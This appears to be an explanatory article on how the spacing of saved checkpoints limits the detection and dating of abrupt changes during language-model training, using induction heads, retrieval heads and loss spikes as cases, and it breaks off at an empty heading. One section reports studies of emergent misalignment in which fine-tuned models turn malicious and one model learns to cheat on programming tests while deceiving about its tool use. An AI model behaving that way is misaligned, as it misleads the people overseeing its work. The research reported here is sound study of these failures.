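# Checkpoint spacing for detecting fast changes during neural network training

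## Checkpoints, training steps and abrupt changes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights at one moment in training. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes, and training adjusts them, usually many thousands of times. Researchers studying when or how a model acquired an ability can rarely observe the training run as it happens, so they usually work from whichever checkpoints were saved.

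Widely spaced checkpoints are fine for slow changes, since a few points are enough to draw a gentle curve. But if a change begins and ends between two neighbouring checkpoints, the researcher has models from before and after the change and none from during it. Researchers also have to choose the spacing before the run, because once training has passed step 1,500, they can't save a checkpoint there without rerunning that stretch of training.

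### Steps, batches and tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a fall of 0.1 nats means the geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct tokens has risen by a factor of about 1.1.

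In one training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text sequences, computes the loss, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower that loss, and moves every weight a little. A step count is therefore the number of weight updates. Batch sizes differ from run to run, so models trained for the same number of steps may have processed different amounts of text.

Models can differ widely in how many tokens they read per step. The Pythia models are 16 language models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, which the research group EleutherAI released with their checkpoints so that others could study training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens a step. Parc-Pythia, a separate set of models, used about 0.5 million tokens a step, according to the model list in *Language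 Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). A Pythia model has therefore read about 2.1 billion tokens by step 1,000, while a Parc-Pythia model needs about 4,000 steps to read that many. If both were plotted against steps, an event that happens at the same token count in each would appear about four times later for Parc-Pythia.

The same step number can mean different amounts of training even within a single model family. According to the Pythia-1B model card on Hugging Face, EleutherAI first trained the 160-million, 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models on batches of 4 million tokens, then later retrained the whole suite at 2 million. The old versions stayed online. By step 1,000, the old 410-million model had trained on twice as much text as the new one.

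The remedy is to convert steps to tokens by multiplying the number of steps by the number of tokens in a batch. If the batch size changes during a run, one has to count the tokens for each batch size separately and add them up. Token counts put two runs on a common scale, but the same event can still occur at different token counts. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that with smaller batches, the abrupt change described in the main example below happens after more steps but fewer tokens. The point at which a change occurs in one run is therefore only a rough guide to when it will occur in a run with a different batch size.

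### What a saved copy contains, and how long it lasts

The weights alone are enough to run the model, test its behaviour and look inside it, but resuming training exactly where it stopped requires more. The optimizer, the procedure that determines how far to move each weight, also stores information from earlier steps. Adam, the optimizer used to train Pythia, maintains two running averages for every weight. PyTorch's developers, whose software library is widely used for neural networks, therefore tell users who want to resume a run to save the optimizer's state along with the weights. The full training state also includes the position in the data, so that the run resumes at the right batch, and the state of the random number generators.

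An experiment in *Pythia* shows why the extra material is useful. Biderman's group wanted to know how the pronouns in the training text affect gender bias in the model. For four model sizes, they loaded the weights and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then repeated the rest of training on the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. With only the weights, they would have had to reset the optimizer state, and the reset might have caused some of the difference they measured.

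The word "checkpoint" covers models saved for two different purposes. Engineers save the full training state at short intervals so that if a large run crashes, they lose minutes or hours of work instead of weeks. These copies are large, and the software typically deletes each one soon after a newer one exists. People also save models to study later. The weights are usually enough for this, but they have to be kept after the run ends. So when a team reports that it "saved every 500 steps", a researcher also needs to know which copies it kept. From here on, "checkpoint" means a copy of the weights kept for study.

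Training software usually logs the loss at every step, or every few steps, because it is a single number that each step computes anyway. A copy of the largest Pythia model, by contrast, takes about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so training runs tend to save the model much less often than they log the loss.

Suppose the log shows a sudden drop in loss at step 1,500, and the nearest checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The log shows when the drop happened to within a few steps, but it records only an average over the whole batch. Researchers can't tell from that average which tokens the model began to predict better, or which part of the network changed. To find out, they would need to run the model as it was at step 1,500, but its weights at that step were not saved.

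### Induction heads

The standard example of an abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this change through the training of 34 models at the AI company Anthropic.

An attention head is a component that, at each token, distributes a fixed amount of weight over that token and the ones before it, and brings in information from the tokens it gives weight to, or "attends" to. An induction head attends to the token that came right after the previous appearance of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token comes next. If a text has mentioned "Ada Quill" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes "Quill" a more likely prediction. This mechanism normally takes two heads in different layers, and a model with only one layer can't implement it. The earlier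 head copies into each position information about the token just before it, and the later head attends to positions where that information matches the current token.

To find such heads, Olsson and colleagues used a prefix-matching test. They drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest, and repeated the sequence four times. They then measured what share of a head's attention went to the token that followed the current one in earlier repeats, which is the token an induction head should attend to, and averaged the result over ten such sequences. Because the tokens are random, memorised facts about English don't help to predict them, and only the repetition does. Scores run from 0 to 1, and three heads that the paper examines closely in its largest model score 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. An induction head must also copy, meaning that it raises the probability of the token it attends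 to.

Their other measurement concerns behaviour. In-context learning, in the sense they use, is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They defined the in-context learning score as

score = L(500) − L(50)

where L(n) is the average loss on the nth token of a text. Later tokens are easier, so the formula gives a negative number, but the paper mostly reports its size as a positive one. The choice of 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, and the authors found that other positions led to the same conclusions.

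The score hardly grows for a while and then jumps. It is under 0.15 nats before roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training and about 0.4 nats after roughly 5 billion. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The score stays there for the rest of training, and it is much the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. Prefix-matching scores rise sharply in the same window. The overall loss also falls visibly faster than just before or just after, which appears as a small bump in the curve. One-layer models show none of these changes. For the large models, the episode takes up perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of training.

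Later writers repeat the figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but other reported ranges start earlier. Olsson and colleagues describe the change in the small models as happening at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), which followed two of the Pythia models, places sharp formation at 1 to 4 billion. A save schedule that covers 1 to 5 billion tokens is therefore safer.

### How closely Olsson and colleagues could look

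The paper uses two very different save schedules. The small models, with one to six layers, trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and the team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. Each model therefore has 200 checkpoints, about 50 million tokens apart, with around 40 in the 1-to-3-billion-token window.

Having that many checkpoints let the team track how individual attention heads affected the model during training, which they could not have done with only a loss log or the finished model. They removed heads one at a time from checkpoint after checkpoint and measured the effect. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training.

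The team used 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of the six full-scale models, which range from 13 million to 13 billion weights. The checkpoints are at powers of two from step 32 to step 131,072, plus one or two at the end. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, just before the window opens at 2.5 billion. If the batch size stays constant, step 4,096 falls at 4.3 billion and step 8,192 at 8.6 billion, so only one checkpoint lies inside the window. In the two largest models, the batch size grew after step 2,048, which makes the next checkpoint later, possibly past the window's end at 5 billion. Checkpoints this far apart can't by themselves locate the window's edges as precisely as 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

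The bump in the loss has the same limitation, because Olsson and colleagues calculated their loss curves by running each checkpoint on a fixed set of 10,000 text samples, not from a per-step log. The published loss curve for a full-scale model therefore connects only 14 or 15 points.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" lists the low time resolution in large models among its reasons for caution. It calls co-occurrence over only 15 points "less surprising and weaker evidence", and adds that so few points make it harder to judge the shape of the curves. Two events that both happen between step 2,048 and step 4,096 look simultaneous on this schedule, whether they are ten steps apart or nearly two thousand. This leaves room for explanations in which induction heads don't cause the improvement in in-context learning. The paper suggests that the model may instead learn at this point to combine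 its layers in general, which would lead to both induction heads and better in-context learning.

To get beyond coincidence in time, they tried to move the event. An attention head finds its target by comparing the current token with a vector, the "key", at each earlier position. They changed the architecture so that each key became an adjustable mixture of its own and its predecessor's:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

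Here α is a number that training adjusts, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The mixture gives a single layer information that an earlier head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models now went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it sooner. The timing of the improvement in in-context learning shifted along with the formation of the induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains why this evidence is useful. Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model depends on the head at that point, which is a weaker claim than that the head's formation produced the ability. The stronger claim is about what happened during training, so evidence for it has to come from when the changes occurred, and the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely that can be known.

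### The Pythia save schedule

Few people outside Anthropic can work with its checkpoints. Much of the public research on training uses Pythia instead, and later sections use Pythia's save schedule as the reference case for their calculations. Biderman and colleagues saved each model at step 0, at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and at every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000, for a total of 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints. EleutherAI added the power-of-two checkpoints when it retrained the suite. At 2,097,152 tokens a step, the run ends at just under 300 billion tokens.

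Pythia's 154 checkpoints cover most of the training run more densely than the 15 that Olsson and colleagues had for their large models, but this advantage nearly disappears around the formation of induction heads. Pythia's checkpoints there fall at 1.07, 2.10, 4.19 and 6.29 billion tokens (steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000), and the first three almost coincide with checkpoints from Olsson and colleagues.

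## How fast different changes happen, and when

To choose a checkpoint spacing, researchers need to estimate when the change will start and how many steps it will last. The precision of published figures for both is limited by the spacing of the checkpoints used to measure them. When a paper dates a change to 6 billion tokens, it often means that the change was visible in the checkpoint at 6 billion but absent from the previous one, which may have been at 1 billion. The change could have happened anywhere in that interval, which is called the bracket.

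### The first few billion tokens

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* gives the closest look at an early transition in public models, using 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It tracked induction and also scored the previous-token heads on which induction heads normally depend. The previous-token score was 0.01 up to about step 256 (half a billion tokens), then rose to 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000 in both models. Induction followed between 1 and 4 billion tokens (steps 480 to 1,900). The whole transition therefore took about 1,400 steps, and most of the rise in the previous-token score took fewer than 750.

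Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, which limited what the study could show. The author had committed in advance to testing whether a certain pattern in a head's weights appears before the head's behaviour does. The pattern was absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, and much of the rise in the behaviour happened between the same two checkpoints. The author concluded that, at this checkpoint spacing, neither comes before the other.

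Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B at eight to ten checkpoints each. All three models use about 1 billion parameters per token, though OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has 7 billion in total. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct position at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position. By this test, Pythia first had three induction heads at 6 billion training tokens, OLMo at 23 billion and OLMoE at 20 billion.

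The preceding checkpoints in the sample were at 1.1 billion tokens for Pythia and 10 billion for OLMo, and OLMo already had two of its three final induction heads at 10 billion. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion, so its heads could have formed at any time up to then. These checkpoints therefore don't establish that the OLMo models were three or four times slower than Pythia to form induction heads.

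The paper also gives a tighter date for Pythia than its headline one. To check how noisy the measure was, Xu measured Pythia-1B at a few extra checkpoints, including step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). The strongest head at that step already scored 125, above the threshold of 50, so at least one induction head had formed by then. This is consistent with the smaller Pythia models.

Models took longer to learn grammar. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tested whether models prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent (chance) to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 60 to 1,900. A smaller bend in the accuracy curve at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned some easier cases, such as irregular plurals, before sentences with a distracting clause. They also identified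 shifts in OLMo-1B at 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, accuracy jumped at 6 billion tokens and levelled off after 55 billion.

The team needed these dates to choose a few checkpoints for closer study, and read them off plots of accuracy and of how similar the models' internal activations were, rather than fitting starting points. The earliest OLMo-1B checkpoint Xu could find is at 2 billion tokens, the same point as the first OLMo "shift", so that date may only reflect where the available checkpoints begin.

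### Changes late in pretraining

Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. OLMo-1B had none up to 52 billion tokens. They made up 7.4 per cent of all heads at 117 billion tokens (step 56,000) and 70.3 per cent at 264 billion (step 126,000). Xu calls this a sharp transition between adjacent published checkpoints.

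The two checkpoints were adjacent in the sample, but OLMo's developers probably published others between them. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, they provide a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which would put 69 more in the gap. If the share of sinks had grown evenly across the gap, it would have risen by less than one percentage point per 1,000 steps, which I doubt anyone would call sharp.

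 Xu does concede, in a list of limitations, that the true rise in OLMo-1B could be sharper or smoother than it looks.

The latest change with a published date is in OLMo-2-7B, a newer AI2 model with 7 billion parameters. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tracked the model's retrieval heads, which copy a needed fact from far back in the text. To find them, Bayram hid a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in a long passage from a book and asked the model for the passphrase. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if, in more than a tenth of the trials, the position it attended to most when the model answered was inside the hidden sentence.

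The model had about 100 such heads for the first 2,014 billion tokens. The count then rose about 3.5-fold and leveled off at 300 to 449. Bayram dated the rise by when the count crossed the midpoint, which was at step 480,000, about halfway through the main stage of pretraining.

These figures come from 45 checkpoints between 84 and 3,859 billion tokens, about one every 20,000 steps. The paper is unclear about whether the count was still low at step 480,000 or had already crossed the midpoint, so the jump could have happened anywhere between steps 460,000 and 500,000. At this spacing, a rise that took 500 steps would look the same as one that took 15,000.

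Finer checkpoints did exist. AI2's *OLMo* code repository offers them "at minimum every 1000 training steps", and the model's page also gives an interval of 1,000. In *Stage clarifications*, a user called Neelectric reported seven missing steps and a few extra checkpoints before step 2,200. None of the missing steps is between 460,000 and 500,000, so there should be 38 checkpoints in that range besides the one at 480,000. These could show whether the rise took one thousand steps or twenty thousand.

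Later in the run, at step 700,000, the number of retrieval heads dropped to 112, while the checkpoints around it had 300 to 400. Bayram treats this as a transient dip. If the drop was real, most of the new retrieval heads disappeared and came back within 40,000 steps. It could also be due to a fault in one saved file or one evaluation. The checkpoints at steps 699,000 and 701,000 would probably show whether it was real.

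The size of the rise is also uncertain. Bayram counts only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the finished OLMo-2-7B, which went through a second training stage. That is fewer than before the rise, so either the second stage undid the change or the count depends heavily on how the test is set up. Bayram notes that the count varies with text length and threshold, and that a single training run can't show whether the jump came from the model or from that run's data and learning-rate schedule.

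### Loss spikes

The open-source project LLM360 had two large loss spikes while training K2-65B, a model with 65 billion parameters. According to LLM360's *K2 Spike 2*, the first began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The team restarted training from checkpoint 160, and training returned to normal. The second spike began at checkpoint 186 of the new run and lasted about 8 checkpoints.

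These spikes lasted longer than the interval between checkpoints, so some checkpoints were saved during them. LLM360's *K2 Spike 1* lists ten checkpoints for the first spike, every second one from 160 to 178, which cover roughly its first half. LLM360 also published the matching checkpoints from the normal run for comparison. Multiplying a spike's duration in checkpoints by the number of steps between K2's checkpoints gives its duration in steps.

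Other spikes are much shorter. Marin, another open project, reports that its 32-billion-parameter model recovered from spikes "pretty quickly, in terms of step count". Its batches held about 34 million tokens, however, so a spike lasting 30 steps would cover about a billion tokens and look slow if measured only in tokens.

The loss log shows when a spike happened, almost to the step. Attention sinks and retrieval heads may leave no obvious mark in the log, so the checkpoints must also show when they formed.

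### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, often for only a few hundred steps. Abrupt changes during fine-tuning can finish in fewer than ten steps. The best-measured example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful data from a narrow area, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

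In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data containing mild or strong errors, with clean data for comparison. They tested the model every 2 steps, which gave 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for malice (the "evil" score) and for made-up claims.

In the medical runs, malice began to rise at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, it had reached 31 with mild errors and 47 with strong ones. Made-up claims began to increase at step 2 and peaked at around 95 between steps 20 and 60. Someone who saved these runs every 50 steps could not have told which trait came first, because the first checkpoint after the original model would already have shown both.

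In the mathematical runs, malice began at steps 160 to 186, but its score stayed below 1, so the effect was very small. In the medical runs, Park and colleagues report that made-up claims lead malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, yet the onsets they give are only about 14 steps apart. The early timing is clear enough for planning, but it is unclear how much warning made-up claims give before malice begins.

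A researcher who doesn't know which trait to watch needs a broader test. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch look for rapid transitions during fine-tuning by measuring how far the distribution of a model's answers shifts. They combine this with plain-English questions that a language model answers about the outputs.

The evidence from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs, is less useful for choosing a spacing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests. Its deception about tool use increased during training, while a comparison model's decreased. This shows the direction of the change, but choosing a spacing also requires knowing how many steps the change took.

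### The timings side by side

In the table, "not resolved" means the checkpoints were too far apart to measure how long the change took. B stands for billion tokens and M for million tokens. Some step counts are converted from token counts.

| Change | Model | Start | Duration | Checkpoint spacing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token and induction heads | Pythia-160M, 410M | About step 480 (1B) | About 1,400 steps (3B) | About 500 to 1,000 steps | *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* |
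| Three induction heads | Pythia-1B | Between steps 512 and 3,000 (1.1B to 6.3B) | Not resolved | About 2,500 steps | Xu |
| Three induction heads | OLMo-1B | Between steps 5,000 and 11,000 (10B to 23B) | Not resolved | 6,000 steps | Xu |
| Three induction heads | OLMoE-1B-7B | By step 5,000 (20B) | Not resolved | No earlier checkpoint | Xu |
| Subject–verb agreement | Pythia-1B | About step 60 (128M) | About 1,850 steps (3.9B) | At best doubling to step 512, then 1,000 steps | Bayazit and colleagues |
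| Subject–verb agreement | OLMo-1B | By about step 1,000 (2B) | In stages, to about step 16,000 (33B) | At best 1,000 steps | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Subject–verb agreement | BLOOM-1B | Between 550M and 6B | Levels off by 55B | Selected checkpoints at 550M, 6B and 55B | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Spread of attention sinks | OLMo-1B | Mostly between steps 56,000 and 126,000 (117B to 264B) | Not resolved | 70,000 steps | Xu |
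| Rise in retrieval heads | OLMo-2-7B | About step 480,000 (2,014B) | Not resolved | About 20,000 steps (84B) | Bayram |
| First loss spike | K2-65B | After checkpoint 160 | About 34 checkpoints | One checkpoint | LLM360 |
| Second loss spike | K2-65B | Checkpoint 186 | About 8 checkpoints | One checkpoint | LLM360 |
| Made-up claims | Qwen2.5-7B, medical data | Step 2 | 18 to 58 steps to the peak | 2 steps | Park and colleagues |
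| Malicious answers | Qwen2.5-7B, medical data | Steps 14 to 16 | 4 to 6 steps to a score of 31 to 47 | 2 steps | Park and colleagues |

### What moves the date

Induction heads are the one case here with a formula for the starting step. The authors of the 2025 study of their emergence trained small models with many combinations of batch size and sequence length, and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each run they fitted straight segments to the curve of prefix-matching scores, and took the first bend as the start. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives the result as

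U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of steps before induction heads start to form, B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, this gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. That falls between step 256, where the previous-token score was still 0.01, and step 512, where it was 0.37. It isn't an independent check, since Pythia models were part of the study, but it shows that the formula dates the beginning of the change and not its end.

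With the sequence length fixed, doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23 per cent and raises the tokens by about 55 per cent. Doubling the sequence length cuts the steps by about 35 per cent and raises the tokens by about 30 per cent. But larger batches seem to stop reducing the steps eventually. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the starting step changed little above 128 sequences per batch, so the formula could give too early a step for a run with very large batches.

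Longer contexts can also slow the formation of induction heads, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found in an artificial in-context learning task. This is compatible with the previous result, because a longer context gives the model more tokens per step and more repetitions to learn from, but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. In ordinary text, the first two effects seem to outweigh the third.

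Repetition in the data affects how long the change takes more than when it starts. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that raising the share of text passages with repeated word pairs made the scores climb more steeply but didn't significantly shift the start. Shorter sequences made the climb gentler, and with 16 tokens or fewer the heads never formed. A checkpoint schedule that catches the change on one dataset may therefore have more or fewer checkpoints during the change on another.

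Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads started forming in that study. The match between Pythia-160M and 410M supports this, as does the similar window that Olsson and colleagues saw across a much larger range of sizes. A small trial run is therefore a reasonable guide to a large one, provided that the batch size and sequence length are the same. It is less clear whether this holds for other changes. For example, we can't tell from a single OLMo-2 model whether a smaller one would also gain retrieval heads at step 480,000.

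Architecture affects when induction heads form, even in tiny models. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, two-layer models formed them after 600 steps when they encoded each token's position with a learned vector, and after about 940 when they encoded it by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Penalizing one kind of structure in the attention weights delayed the learned-vector models from 600 steps to about 1,740. All five runs in the fastest group formed their heads at exactly step 600, which suggests that the tests were too infrequent to show the differences between the runs.

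The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Halving it should roughly double the number of steps needed for the same movement, at least while training is stable and the gradients keep pointing in similar directions. This is a rule of thumb, because none of the studies in the table changed the learning rate alone. It suggests that a change may start at a different step in a run with a different peak rate or a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the rate climbs from near zero.

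### Why early changes are short, and which ones break the pattern

Early in training, the model still has many simple regularities to learn, and many of them help on almost every batch. The gradients are large and agree from step to step, so the weights move quickly in a consistent direction. Later, the remaining regularities are rarer or harder to learn, and each improvement takes more steps. Loss curves often follow a power law, in which each doubling of the step count removes a similar fraction of the remaining reducible loss. On such a curve, progress between two checkpoints depends more on the ratio of their step counts than on the difference.

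Early changes would therefore naturally take fewer steps. Pythia's induction window runs from about step 480 to step 1,900, a fourfold increase in 1,400 steps. A fourfold window starting at step 20,000 would last 60,000 steps. Some later changes are similarly long. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, for example, the weight patterns of Pythia's other heads kept drifting slowly from 4 billion tokens to the end of training at 300 billion.

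The retrieval heads in OLMo-2 don't fit the fourfold pattern. A fourfold window starting at step 480,000 would end at step 1,920,000, about a million steps after the study's last checkpoint. Even if the rise was spread over three of Bayram's intervals, it took 60,000 steps, an eighth of the training before it. A schedule designed around proportional growth would probably have placed no checkpoint during the rise.

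Individual heads can also change roles late in training. Xu found that the first set of induction heads to form overlapped with the final set by only about a third. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads scored above 150 at first and 3 or less by the end. The model could do induction throughout, so a behavioural test would not have detected that the heads responsible were being replaced.

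Loss spikes break the pattern for a different reason. They come from unstable optimization, where an unusual batch or an oversized update can move the weights to values with higher loss, and they can happen at any stage of training. A spike lasts until the optimizer recovers, and there is no reason for the recovery time to grow in proportion to the step number.

Changes become short again when fine-tuning starts, because the data and the goal are new and there are easy gains that help on almost every batch. A model may have trained for hundreds of thousands of steps before Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, but the step that mattered for catching the change was step 14 of fine-tuning.

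## What a given spacing can detect and how precisely it can date

When a behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, simple arithmetic on D, the number of steps between them, gives most of the information the two checkpoints contain about when it appeared.

### Dating a change that lasts

The safest single guess is the middle of the bracket, which is wrong by at most D/2. If the change is equally likely to have happened at any point in the bracket, the error x is uniformly distributed between −D/2 and D/2. The average of x² is then D²/12, so the typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is D/√12, or about 0.29D. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the midpoint is off by at most 500 steps, with a standard deviation of 289 steps, or about 0.6 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size.

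Papers often date a change to the first checkpoint that shows it. This date is never too early, but it is D/2 too late on average, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is D/√3, twice that of the midpoint. Xu dated OLMo-1B's third induction head to 23 billion tokens. The bracket runs from step 5,000 to step 11,000, so the midpoint would be step 8,000, or about 17 billion tokens, give or take 3,000 steps.

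Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely we can measure how long a change takes. If a change has not begun at one checkpoint and is complete at the next, D steps later, it may have taken anywhere from one step to nearly D steps. Coarse checkpoints can therefore show that a change took less than D steps, but not that it was sudden, because any gradual change shorter than D can look like a jump. If the score rose by h between the two checkpoints, the true curve must have been at least as steep as h/D somewhere between them, but there is no upper limit on how steep it was.

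### Short-lived changes and the order of events

A temporary change, such as a loss spike, can fall entirely between two checkpoints. If it lasts w steps, and w is less than the spacing D, a checkpoint catches it only if it starts within the w steps before that checkpoint. Those starting points make up w out of every D steps, so the probability of catching the change is w/D. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps catch a 300-step spike 30 per cent of the time. If a run has five such spikes at unrelated times, there is a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of missing all of them. To guarantee at least one checkpoint inside the spike, D can be no larger than w, and to guarantee k of them, no larger than w/k.

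Here w is the time during which the researcher's test would detect the change, which may be shorter than the change itself. If the last 100 steps of a 300-step spike look normal on the test, the probability falls to 20 per cent. The formula also assumes that the timing of the change is independent of the save schedule. If a team raises the learning rate at step 10,000 and causes a 300-step spike, the spike falls between the checkpoints saved at steps 10,000 and 11,000, and neither captures it.

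To tell which of two events came first, a researcher needs a checkpoint between them. If the events are g steps apart and g is less than the checkpoint spacing D, the probability that a checkpoint falls between them is g/D, by the same argument as before. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, two events 100 steps apart have a 10 per cent chance of being separated. If the events fall in neighbouring brackets, their order is clear, but the gap between them could be anything up to 2D.

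When checkpoints are far apart, changes that happened one after another can look simultaneous. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) may have had this problem in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, where they studied BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. They tested how well it guessed a hidden word from stretches of text of different lengths. In ordinary training, it improved at every length at once. When they penalized attention between grammatically related words, it improved on long stretches first and on shorter ones later. This could mean that ordinary training merges several changes into one. But in ordinary training the improvement came later, when the team was saving checkpoints less often, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why it looked simultaneous across lengths.

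Finer spacing can show which of two closely timed changes began first. After the public Pythia checkpoints showed hints of induction learning, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained a new copy of Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before the measured influence between repeated tokens did. With 1,000-step spacing, both rises could easily have started between the same two checkpoints.

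### Pythia's checkpoints in the induction window

At Pythia's batch size, the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens from Anthropic's models runs from step 1,192 to step 2,384. Pythia's nearby checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so only step 2,000 falls inside. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a window of 1,192 steps always contains at least one and has a 19 per cent chance of containing a second.

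The window of 1 to 4 billion tokens, which *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* found in Pythia itself, runs from step 477 to step 1,907. It contains two checkpoints, one at step 512, just 35 steps after the window opens, and one at step 1,000, about a third of the way through. The next checkpoint, at step 2,000, comes 93 steps after the window closes, so no checkpoint covers the last 900 steps or so of the window. The wider range of 1 to 5 billion tokens contains all three checkpoints.

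These checkpoints are too few to show the shape of the curve, and they are unlikely to show which of two events within the window came first. A finer schedule, such as saving every 100 steps at Pythia's batch size, would put 12 checkpoints in the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window.

### Turning a curve into a date

Most metrics give a score at each checkpoint instead of a yes or no, so researchers need a rule for choosing one point on the curve. Chen and colleagues looked for the sharpest bend:

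break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the metric and Δ is a number of steps the researcher chooses. The first bracket is how much the metric rises in the next Δ steps, and the second is how much it rose in the previous Δ. The difference is largest where the curve accelerates most, which for a rising score is near the start of the rise. For a falling loss, the researcher has to reverse the sign, or the difference will be largest where the loss levels off.

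A second rule dates the change to the step at which the metric crosses the midpoint between its levels before and after the change. Bayram used this rule for the retrieval heads in OLMo-2. The rule requires the metric to be flat both before and after the change. If the metric keeps drifting upwards afterwards, the midpoint depends on where the researcher decides the change ended.

These rules can disagree even with a checkpoint at every step and no noise. For example, a hypothetical S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches half its full height at step 5,000 and takes 1,000 steps to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of that height.

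| Rule | Date given | Share of the rise completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpest bend, very small Δ | About step 4,700 | 21% |
| Sharpest bend, Δ = 500 | About step 4,610 | 15% |
| Sharpest bend, Δ = 1,000 | About step 4,400 | 7% |
| Sharpest bend, Δ = 2,000 | About step 3,920 | 1% |
| Crossing the midpoint | Step 5,000 | 50% |

The dates are up to 1,080 steps apart, more than Pythia's usual spacing. With a wide Δ, the formula compares the whole rise with the flat stretch before it, so its value peaks when t is well before the rise begins. A small Δ avoids this but makes the result more sensitive to noise. The formula adds f(t + Δ) and f(t − Δ) and subtracts twice f(t), so if each score has an independent error of size s, the result has an error of √6 × s, or about 2.4s. When Δ is already small, halving it cuts the measured bend to about a quarter but leaves this error unchanged.

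Interpolation, or filling in values between checkpoints, also limits how precisely a change can be dated. Chen and colleagues describe calculating the bend at step 50,000 by imputing values from checkpoints at steps 45,000 and 55,000. If the value at 50,000 comes from a straight line between those two, the rises on either side of it are equal and the bend there is exactly zero. More generally, with evenly spaced checkpoints, straight-line interpolation and a Δ no larger than the spacing, the sharpest bend is always at a saved checkpoint. The date can therefore look accurate to the nearest step even though only saved steps could have been chosen.

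The choice of interpolation method also changes the date that a simple threshold rule gives. In Pythia-160M and 410M, the previous-token score was 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. A straight line between those points crosses 0.5 at step 621, or at step 595 if the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the step. The midpoint between the two checkpoints is step 756. None of these estimates is clearly right, and the data fully support only a crossing between steps 512 and 1,000.

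### Change-point methods on uneven checkpoints

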